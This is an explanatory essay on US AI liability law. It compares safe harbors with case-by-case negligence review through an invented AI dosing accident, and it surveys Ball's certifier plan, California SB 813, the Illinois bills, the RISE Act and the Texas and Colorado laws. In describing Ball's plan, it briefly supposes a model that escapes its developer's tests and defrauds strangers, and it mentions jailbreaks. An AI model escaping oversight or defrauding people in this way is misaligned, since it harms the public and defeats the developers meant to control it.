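# Safe harbors and case-by-case review in AI regulation: how each affects effort on safety

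## What is a safe harbor, and how does it differ from judging each case on its facts?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects anyone who follows a specified procedure from a specified kind of liability. In AI regulation, the procedure might be an outside audit, a set of tests or a published technical standard, and the protection usually covers the developer, the company that builds the model. Under case-by-case review, the company has no such assurance in advance. If something goes wrong, a court or regulator considers all the circumstances and decides whether the company behaved reasonably. Lawmakers writing AI bills have tried both approaches and several mixtures of them, and each gives companies a different reason to spend money on safety.

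Safe harbors are common in American law, though Congress rarely uses the name. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found the phrase in the titles of only a handful of sections of the US Code, but in the annotations to hundreds. In hiring, for example, more than a million American employers a year use E-Verify, a federal service for checking that a person may legally work. According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025), an employer who ran the check faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. Some policy papers, such as *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, use "safe harbor" in a different sense, to mean legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.

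### One accident under four rules

An invented case shows how much the legal weight of a certificate can matter. A developer sells an AI model that checks drug doses, and a hospital (the "deployer" in AI law) uses it on its wards. A certifier, here a state-approved private auditor, runs its full list of tests, and the model passes them all. Before launch, an engineer proposes another round of tests on doses for newborns, which would cost $200,000. In a memo, the engineer estimates a one in ten chance of a serious injury without those tests. Managers decline because the certifier does not require them. A year later, the model approves a tenfold overdose, and an infant suffers permanent harm that a court would value at $6 million. The family sues the developer.

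Full immunity for certified developers ends the suit almost at once. The judge finds that the certificate was genuine and covered this use of the model, and dismisses the claim, so no jury sees the memo. The family can still sue the hospital, unless the legislature has shielded deployers too.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court treats the certificate as proof of reasonable care unless the family proves otherwise. The memo may well be enough to do that, but to get it, the family's lawsuit must reach discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. A family with weaker evidence would probably lose.

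If the audit counts only as evidence, the jury sees both the certificate and the memo. The family must prove carelessness, as any plaintiff must. The developer's lawyers can argue that the company was careful because it passed every test, but the jury may disagree.

Where the legislature has passed no special rule, the state's ordinary accident law applies. In most states the trial would look much the same as under the evidence rule, because judges already let juries hear about compliance with safety standards. Pennsylvania is an exception. Its Supreme Court broadly declared such evidence inadmissible in product liability cases in late 2023 (Wittlin, *Evidence of Compliance*, 2024), so a developer there might be unable to mention the audit when answering a claim that its model was defective.

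The developer behaves the same way in all four versions. The versions differ in whether running the newborn tests, which the certifier never asked for, could have helped the developer in court, and under full immunity the tests could not have helped.

### What a court asks when there is no harbor

The family's most obvious claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Its best-known formulation comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Open Casebook's *The Fault Standard* reprints. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly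 to blame. Hand reasoned that the duty to take a precaution depends on three quantities: the probability P of the accident, the size L of the loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L

In the dosing case, B is $200,000 and P × L is a tenth of $6 million, or $600,000. If the extra tests would have caught the fault, the developer should have run them. If the chance of injury had been one in a hundred, the expected loss would have been $60,000 and skipping the tests would have been reasonable, even though the infant suffered the same harm.

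Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reviewed a long line of earlier decisions about absent attendants and concluded that they yield no general rule, because the danger varies with the weather and with how crowded the harbor is. He then held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. This is pure case-by-case review, because the owner learned what the duty was about three years after the barge sank. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that judges treat as persuasive but not binding, keeps the same three factors.

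Following common practice in a trade is no sure defense either. Hand established that in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an opinion Whitney reproduces under the same title. Two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 met a gale off the New Jersey coast, and two barges sank. A radio forecast would have sent the tugs to shelter, but their only receivers belonged to the crews and did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios at the time, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required."

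Voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, are the AI counterpart of custom. Fryc argues in *Incentives or Obligations?* that courts can use these frameworks to judge reasonable care even where no statute mentions them. Under the reasoning in *Hooper*, a developer that follows one has a good argument that it took reasonable care, but a court could still find that it didn't.

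The family could also sue in strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Section 402A of the older *Restatement (Second)*, from 1965, makes sellers liable for physical harm caused by defective and unreasonably dangerous products, and the great majority of states have adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The defect can be in how one unit was made, in the design of the whole line or in the warnings. In design cases, many courts still weigh the risk against the cost of a safer alternative, which brings strict liability closer to negligence. Fryc thinks harm from AI would most likely count as a product defect, though the law has not settled the point. Negligence and strict liability claims are both part of the developer's background liability, which is the liability it would face without a safe harbor.

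### How much obeying a rule counts

The default American rule, set out in section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, is that a court may consider a product's compliance with safety regulations in deciding whether it is defective, but compliance does not settle the question. Soule (2017), in *The Effect of Safety Regulations on Product Defect Claims*, quotes the drafters' explanation that most such regulations set only a minimum "below which product sellers fall only at their peril," so a court may still find that the product should have been safer. The law firm Carr Maloney (2019) cites the same principle for negligence from the *Restatement (Second)*. In Compliance's *Using Standards to Defend the Product* notes that private certification marks, such as the UL mark on electrical goods, also count as minimums.

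*Brooks v. Beech Aircraft*, a New Mexico opinion published by NMOneSource, shows that the default has real force. A pilot died in the crash of a light aircraft built in 1968 without shoulder harnesses. Neither federal regulations nor any industry guideline required harnesses in such planes at the time, but the court still sent the case back for trial because negligence and unreasonable risk remained in dispute. According to Soule, plaintiffs in such cases can argue that the industry weakened the regulation, that the manufacturer kept data from the agency, or that the regulation is out of date. All three arguments could apply to an AI audit, and the last seems the most likely to, given how quickly the models change.

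Several states give compliance more weight and presume that a compliant product is not defective. How much this protects a manufacturer depends on details that the statutes often leave out. Some presumptions "burst," or drop out of the trial, as soon as the plaintiff offers contrary evidence. Others remain unless the plaintiff persuades the jury otherwise. Texas, in the version Soule describes, lets a plaintiff overcome the presumption by proving either that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the agency. In the dosing case, the family could use the memo to argue that the certifier's test list was inadequate.

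Complete bars to liability are rare, and the ones Soule collects are narrow. Idaho's courts rejected a claim over flammable clothing that met the federal flammability rule. California's courts rejected a claim that a nonprescription drug needed warnings in Spanish, because regulators required labels only in English. Under Washington's *RCW 7.72.050*, a defendant has an absolute defense if the feature that caused the injury met a mandatory specification in a government contract. In each example, public authorities had already ruled on the specific feature in dispute. A safe harbor based on a general audit, of the kind California legislators considered in SB 813, could protect developers much more broadly, because it could cover points the certifier never examined.

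Violating a safety rule usually affects liability more than complying with one. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, someone who violates a safety statute without excuse is automatically negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect people like the victim. *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) allows a few excuses, including a reasonable attempt to comply and a confusingly written requirement. Similarly, under Section 4 of the products Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Both rules treat regulations as a minimum, so violating one shows fault, while complying shows only that the company did the minimum. However, Soule found few recent decisions that apply the products rule strictly, and Massachusetts treats a violation only as evidence. Texas and Michigan give compliance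 more weight than violation, since they presume in favor of manufacturers that comply but not against those that don't.

### Affirmative defenses and preemption

Legislators can also write protection as an affirmative defense, a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and prove. In the dosing case, the developer would have to show that it met the conditions, so it could lose the protection if its records had a gap. A complete affirmative defense and an immunity can lead to the same verdict, but a company relying on the defense may have to fight the case for longer.

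Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, including lawsuits brought under it. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), this happens when Congress says so expressly, when state law conflicts with federal law, or when Congress has indicated that a whole area is closed to the states. Car safety cases show how hard the boundary is to draw. Congress provided that meeting a federal vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," and the Arizona Court of Appeals (2005) quoted those words in rejecting a manufacturer's argument for express preemption. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing driver's airbag because it conflicted with the federal standard. In 2011, the same court allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt. Geistfeld reports in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014) that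 many scholars regard preemption, negligence per se and the compliance defense as a muddle with no coherent theory behind them.

A company has to do something to qualify for a safe harbor, but Congress could use preemption to bar state lawsuits over AI without requiring an audit or anything else from developers in return. This difference matters for safety spending.

### Rules, standards and shipwrecks

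Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 60, while a judge fills in the content of a standard afterwards, as with negligence or a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Safe harbors combine the two forms, and Cauble (2015), in *Safe Harbors in Tax Law*, analyzes them together with presumptions as hybrids. Stumpff Morrison (2013), in *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion*, describes keeping a vague standard as the default while specifying outcomes in advance for the situations most likely to come up.

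The specified outcome can be good or bad for the person concerned. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), an article by University of Texas law professor Susan Morse, names both kinds in its title. If the duty is to drive at a reasonable speed, a safe harbor might declare that anyone below 50 is driving reasonably and leave higher speeds for a judge to assess. A sure shipwreck might declare that anyone above 100 is driving unlawfully and leave lower speeds to the judge. For AI, immunity after an audit is a safe harbor, and a flat ban on releasing an untested model would be a sure shipwreck. Morse argues that the two create different incentives, according to a summary in the blog note *convergence versus bunching* (2015).

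Safe harbors tend to cause bunching, which means that people cluster at the point where protection begins. In Morse's example, a government promises not to question lobbyists who spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official, and lobbyists then tend to spend exactly $10. Something similar happened in Texas schools. In 2004 the state education agency told districts that their special education policies would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, just above the threshold, though a statewide average cannot show why each district acted as it did. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

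The Texas figures also show people treating a safe harbor as a limit. In *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025), Morse argues that a harbor does not determine whether conduct outside it is lawful. An uncertified developer could therefore still win its case by showing that it took reasonable care, but hospitals, insurers or investors might refuse to deal with it. Morse finds that intermediaries often avoid whatever falls outside a harbor, to save on checking or to avoid risk. For example, some employers reject anyone who fails an E-Verify check, even if the applicant could prove eligibility with other documents.

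### What a harbor can protect against

Legal protection may cover private lawsuits, regulators' penalties or punitive damages, and a company can have one kind of protection without the others. According to Fryc, Colorado's AI Act as first passed offered developers and deployers an affirmative defense in actions brought by the state attorney general, tied to recognized risk management frameworks. A safe harbor limited to such actions would protect the dosing developer from a fine but not from the family's $6 million claim.

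Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. According to Soule, Ohio and Tennessee bar them when the product complied with safety regulations, while a Minnesota court allowed them despite compliance with a federal flammability test. Without such a bar, following industry standards helps a defendant show good faith but does not always prevent punitive damages. Fryc cites one manufacturer that met industry standards but resisted safer designs because of their cost, and another that knew of a remaining danger and neither warned of it nor fixed it. The managers who read the engineer's memo and declined the tests could face the same accusation. Under a harbor limited to punitive damages, the developer would not owe those damages but would still owe the family compensation if the jury found it negligent.

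## What have American AI bills and laws offered developers in return for certification or compliance?

American legislators have drafted nearly every kind of protection described above for AI developers, from near-total immunity to a rule of evidence. Most of the stronger versions have failed or been weakened. California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a complete defense for certified models. By the time the governor signed it in September 2026, only a sentence about the weight of an audit in court was left.

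### Ball's plan for private certifiers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues in detail for giving certified AI developers immunity from some lawsuits. Ball, a policy researcher, was then a fellow at Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, and at two other organizations. Under the plan, a legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the AI industry. Each certifier writes its own safety and security standards. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, choose whether to be certified and by whom, and the certifier audits each participating developer once a year. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort (the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability) over harm that other people cause by misusing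 its models.

The immunity covers only some harms, such as when a customer uses a model for fraud or a cyberattack and the victim sues the developer. It does not apply when a model escapes from the developer's own tests and defrauds strangers, and it leaves civil rights and consumer protection law unchanged. The developer in the dosing case would not be protected, because the hospital used the model as intended. Where the immunity does apply, the victim would have to show more than ordinary carelessness to overcome it: the developer must have been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless.

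A certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission reviews each certifier periodically and can cancel its license if it was negligent, for instance by ignoring its clients' breaches. Every developer that relied on that certifier then loses its immunity.

Ball accepts that tort law suits many AI harms, especially those from businesses' use of models, but argues for keeping misuse by customers out of the courts. Providers of other basic technologies already have similar protection. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and a power company may be liable when a neglected line starts a fire but not when a customer misuses electricity. Negligence also depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball argues that this test fails for a product that imitates human intelligence, since almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable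 use of it.

Ball's other reasons concern the courts. Judges and jurors with no expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whichever cases reached them, and one bad ruling could set American developers back months in a race with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, against 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

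The comparison with telephones seems weaker than the points about courts, because a developer can do much more about misuse than a phone company can do about what callers say to each other. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) among the safeguards that only developers can take the lead on. A court in a misuse case would ask whether the developer had neglected those safeguards. Ball also notes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas joining a certifier would be voluntary.

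Critics also worry that certifiers competing for customers would relax their standards. Ball replies that the commission could cancel a certifier's license. If a developer certified by a lenient certifier caused a disaster, the commission would cancel that certifier's license and its other customers would lose their immunity too, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was only slightly too lenient could keep its license. To address conflicts of interest inside the certifiers, Ball suggests rules on divestment and a cap on staff from the industry.

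For safety spending, the most important objection is that immunity removes developers' reason to do more than the certifier asks. Ball answers that certifiers would demand a higher level of care than the law does now, and that joining would be voluntary. Developers could choose between certification and ordinary liability, which Ball describes as a kind of market test. But a developer might choose certification because it costs less, regardless of its effect on safety. It would be better to judge certifiers by the number of injuries and losses their clients' models cause, as Ball suggests lawmakers eventually do.

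### California's SB 813

The California Senate was already considering a similar bill, sponsored by Fathom and carried by Senator Jerry McNerney, when Ball's paper came out. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it, and could revoke a designation if, for example, a certified model caused significant harm.

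The version of March 26, 2025 made certification an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, as long as the model was certified at the time of the injury. The defense excluded only intentional misconduct. It went well beyond Ball's plan by covering a model's errors in normal use as well as misuse, shielding deployers and users as well as developers, and protecting even reckless defendants. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. In the dosing case, the family would lose against both the developer and the hospital. The engineer's memo would not help them, because it shows a decision to save money rather than an intent to hurt anyone.

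Consumer groups and industry groups both opposed the bill, for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary if the certifier's standards were good, because a developer could already tell the court that it had followed them. They also argued that the defense would be unfair if the standards were bad. A coalition of civil society groups objected that a developer would keep its defense even if, at the time of the accident, the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate or the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier.

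The industry groups said less about immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies and give companies a larger role. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they doubted that ordinary agencies could keep pace with the technology.

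The committee's analysis firmly opposed immunity. It contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom that would have required safeguards from developers of powerful models. According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have set a floor for safety, while SB 813 set a ceiling because a developer needed to do only enough to keep its certificate. The analysis also pointed out that the defense gave deployers a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing of a danger brought a company closer to intentional misconduct.

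McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee passed the bill 10 to 0. Under the resulting version of May 1, described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care if the certificate was valid when the injury happened. Deployers no longer had any protection. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This wording resembles a "bursting" presumption, so the engineer's memo would probably have been enough to overcome it. The appropriations committee's staff warned that the presumption might bring more claims and more complex proceedings, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each eight-hour court day.

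By January 2026, the presumption had been removed, so a certificate no longer changed anything in court. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill under which a new state commission would designate certifiers, now called independent verification organizations, to certify models that met the certifiers' requirements. TechNet remained opposed, arguing that the scheme lacked "clear incentives" and would create uncertainty in a young industry. It was right to question the incentives, since a developer would have had to pay for an audit and would have gained little beyond a better reputation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Abundance Institute now opposed the bill too. The Consumer Attorneys still opposed it, although the immunity they had attacked was gone. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

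In the Assembly, the bill again addressed lawsuits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), amendments proposed at a hearing on July 1 would make an audit done to the commission's standards relevant to a lawsuit over AI harm, but not decisive. The Consumer Attorneys no longer appeared among the opponents, and groups such as Oakland Privacy and Children Now supported the bill. The remaining opposition came from business groups. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state approaches, citing a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could write standards for everything from medicine to transportation.

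The final law has no commission and instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organizations, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reprints the text Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the framework voluntary and gives its effective date as January 1. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone outside it from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade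 association, opposed them because California would be setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

The sentence on lawsuits provides that an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case alleging that an AI system caused harm. This is close to the ordinary American rule on compliance with safety regulations, so it may change little in a California courtroom. But it makes it hard for a judge to exclude an audit altogether, as a Pennsylvania judge might. The sentence also covers audits whether or not the model passed. If an auditor had warned the dosing developer about newborns, the family could presumably use the report against it. The same section prevents courts from finding a company liable solely because it did not comply with a standard.

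Under the signed law, the dosing developer still has a legal reason to run the extra newborn tests. The March 2025 version would have removed that reason. But the signed law gives developers little reason to buy an audit.

### Illinois and the largest disasters

SB 3444, an Illinois bill of February 2026, offered developers of frontier models protection from liability for catastrophes, which it called "critical harms". A developer qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. The bill did not require an audit. It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

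Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that critical harms meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone create or use. The family in the dosing case could therefore have sued as before, while the families of people killed in a biological attack could have recovered from the developer only by proving intent or recklessness. One of Ball's variants instead gives full immunity for smaller harms and weaker protection, or none, above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. An argument for shielding developers from liability for the largest harms is that a single verdict could bankrupt them. But the public also has most reason to want extra precautions against those harms.

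A developer could also satisfy the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A company that had already done either would have had little left to do to gain immunity. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

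OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach focused on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use them (Quartz, 2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favor and called for a federal framework in place of inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

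Two law professors who spoke to Munis were just as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the trade "pretty indefensible," because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Munis also noted that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. The recklessness exception partly answers this criticism, since a developer that knowingly ignored its own plan might count as reckless, but it would not address a plan that was poor to begin with.

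SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. On May 22 the chamber sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That spring the legislature passed a different frontier bill, SB 315, which included an audit requirement but no liability shield. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315. About two months earlier, OpenAI had backed SB 3444, which offered developers a liability shield without requiring audits.

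StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. The act applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and hire an outside auditor annually to check that they comply with the act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's review of other states' laws, auditors get all the materials they reasonably need and must report any material departure from the act, along with the developer's explanation. The Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full reports, while the public gets a summary.

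SB 315 makes the audit compulsory, so the legislature did not need to offer immunity as an incentive. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* criticizes the act for giving individuals no right to sue. That is a real limit, but the act leaves existing claims in place, whereas SB 3444 would have blocked negligence suits over the largest harms. Under SB 315, an injured person can still bring whatever claims ordinary Illinois law allows, and their lawyer might well want to see the audit.

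### Immunity for disclosure in the RISE Act

In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on June 12, 2025. The bill, *S. 2081* (U.S. Senate, 2025), offered developers immunity for errors by AI products that "learned professionals," such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving clients. To qualify, a developer had to publish a model specification and a model card describing the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations before releasing the product. It could black out trade secrets in the specification only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it had to justify each redaction in writing. It also had to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the tasks it suits.

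The developer then had 30 days to update the documents whenever it released a new version or discovered a serious new way for the product to fail. If it missed the deadline, it lost its immunity for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity also did not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill would have overridden state law for claims within the safe harbor, except in cases of fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

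No outside body would have checked the documents or the product. Developers would have had to tell professionals about faults but not fix them, on the theory that professionals have a duty to understand their tools. Suppose a doctor or pharmacist used the dosing model. If the developer had tested newborn doses, found the fault and published it, it would probably have kept its immunity without fixing the model, unless a court thought it reckless to sell the model at all. If it had never run the tests, it would have had no known fault to publish, and the family's best argument would be that managers were reckless to ignore the engineer's memo. The Act therefore gave developers a stronger reason to document what they knew than to find out more.

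The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress did not pass it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which dropped the exchange of immunity for disclosure and moved toward compulsory audits. According to the California Assembly committee's summary, large frontier developers would have to retain federally licensed verification organizations twice a year to check compliance and judge whether the developers' safety measures were adequate. A federal center could refer problems to the attorney general. Nothing in the summary suggests that passing an audit would protect a developer from lawsuits.

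### Texas and Colorado

Texas offers a defense that mentions a risk management framework, but complying with the framework is not enough by itself. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Under section 552.105 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, feedback from others, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

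Following the NIST framework is therefore not enough, because the company must also have found the violation. A company that found it through testing would not need to have followed the framework. The defense applies to the attorney general's action for penalties, not to private lawsuits. The same section protects a company when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. This resembles Ball's immunity for misuse, except that the company needs no certificate and the protection again covers only the state's penalties.

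Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Its affirmative defense required more than the Texas one. A company had to prove both that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it complied with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Like the Texas defense, it applied only to actions brought by the attorney general. The legislature repealed it in May 2026 through SB 26-189, before it took effect, so no company ever relied on it and there is no evidence from Colorado of how such a defense changes behavior.

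### Bills that would add liability

Some legislators instead tried in 2026 to make developers easier to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026) would have created product liability claims against AI developers for defective design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and breach of an express warranty. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also sponsored the audit law. A deployer would have been liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product or caused harm by intentionally misusing it against the terms of the warranty. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* (2026), from Senator Rachel Ventura, used nearly the same terms.

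An Illinois House bill, HB 5044, would have classed chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable for harm the chatbots cause, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that testified for the bill and wrote the model bill it was based on. Anthropic backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261. Munis writes that it would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Weil has also worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

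The descriptions of these bills include no certificate or audit that would reduce the liability. The bills would still make a safe harbor more valuable to developers, because they would raise the liability that it removes. A developer facing strict liability for a chatbot would do more to get immunity than one that expected to win most negligence cases.

The table lists the terms of the main measures. For Ball's plan and for bills that failed, it describes what they would have done.

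| Measure | Required process | Protection | Exceptions and limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan (April 2025) | Meet a licensed private certifier's standards; annual audit | Immunity from tort suits over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence; loss of the certificate or of the certifier's license | Proposal |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Certification of the model by a private body that the attorney general designates | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims, for developers, deployers and users | Intentional misconduct | Replaced by amendment |
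| California SB 813, May 2025 version | Same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Contrary admissible evidence | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 813, January 2026 version | Certification by an independent verification organization | None | None needed | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 813, as signed | Voluntary audit to a standard identified under the law | Audit is relevant evidence | Audit does not settle the case | Signed September 9, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
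| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and transparency report, or accept EU requirements or a federal agreement | Immunity for critical harms | Intent, recklessness | Returned to the Assignments committee in May 2026; not enacted |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Published risk framework; compulsory annual outside audit | None | None needed | Signed July 2026 |
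| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model card, specification and known limitations; update within 30 days | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, harm from a missed update | Introduced June 2025; not enacted |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Discover the violation by testing, feedback, agency guidelines, or internal review under a recognized framework | Defense against the attorney general's penalties | Framework compliance alone is not enough; no effect on private injury suits | In force since January 1, 2026 |
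| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discover and cure the violation, and comply with a recognized framework | Affirmative defense against the attorney general | Company must prove both conditions; no effect on private injury suits | Repealed May 2026 before taking effect |
| Illinois SB 3590 and SB 3502 | None | None; would add product liability claims | Not applicable | Introduced February 2026 |
| Illinois HB 5044 | None | None; would make chatbot providers strictly liable | Not applicable | Committee testimony in May 2026 |

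## How are AI developers and deployers judged case by case today?

None of the state laws described above protects an AI developer from a private injury suit, so ordinary accident law still covers most harm from AI in the United States. The leading cases have produced early rulings and a settlement, but no verdict yet on whether a developer took reasonable care.

### The steps of a lawsuit

The plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care, which is usually easy when a product physically injures somebody. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, and that they owe this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. In the dosing case, both the developer and the hospital would owe the infant a duty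 of care.

Duty is harder to establish when someone else uses the model to cause harm. Courts now tend to excuse a manufacturer only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, but some have shielded gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse. OpenAI is asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman sued a chatbot's developer over sexually explicit images that the chatbot allegedly made from photographs of her. She did not sue the users who requested the images.

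A developer's safety research can count against it at this stage, because a published warning about a danger is evidence that the developer foresaw it. Keeping quiet would probably help little, though, since outside experts have warned of many of the same dangers.

The family would next have to prove breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or, in a product liability claim, a defect. Safety work helps a defendant most at this step. The dosing developer could show the jury its test results, its reasons for choosing those tests and the warnings it gave the hospital. The family would answer with the engineer's memo. Other developers' practices also matter, because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The jury would judge the hospital separately, perhaps on whether a pharmacist checked the dose.

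Test records also matter under strict product liability if they show that the design was sound or that no safer design was practical. But in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product, and the few rulings available left room for states to differ.

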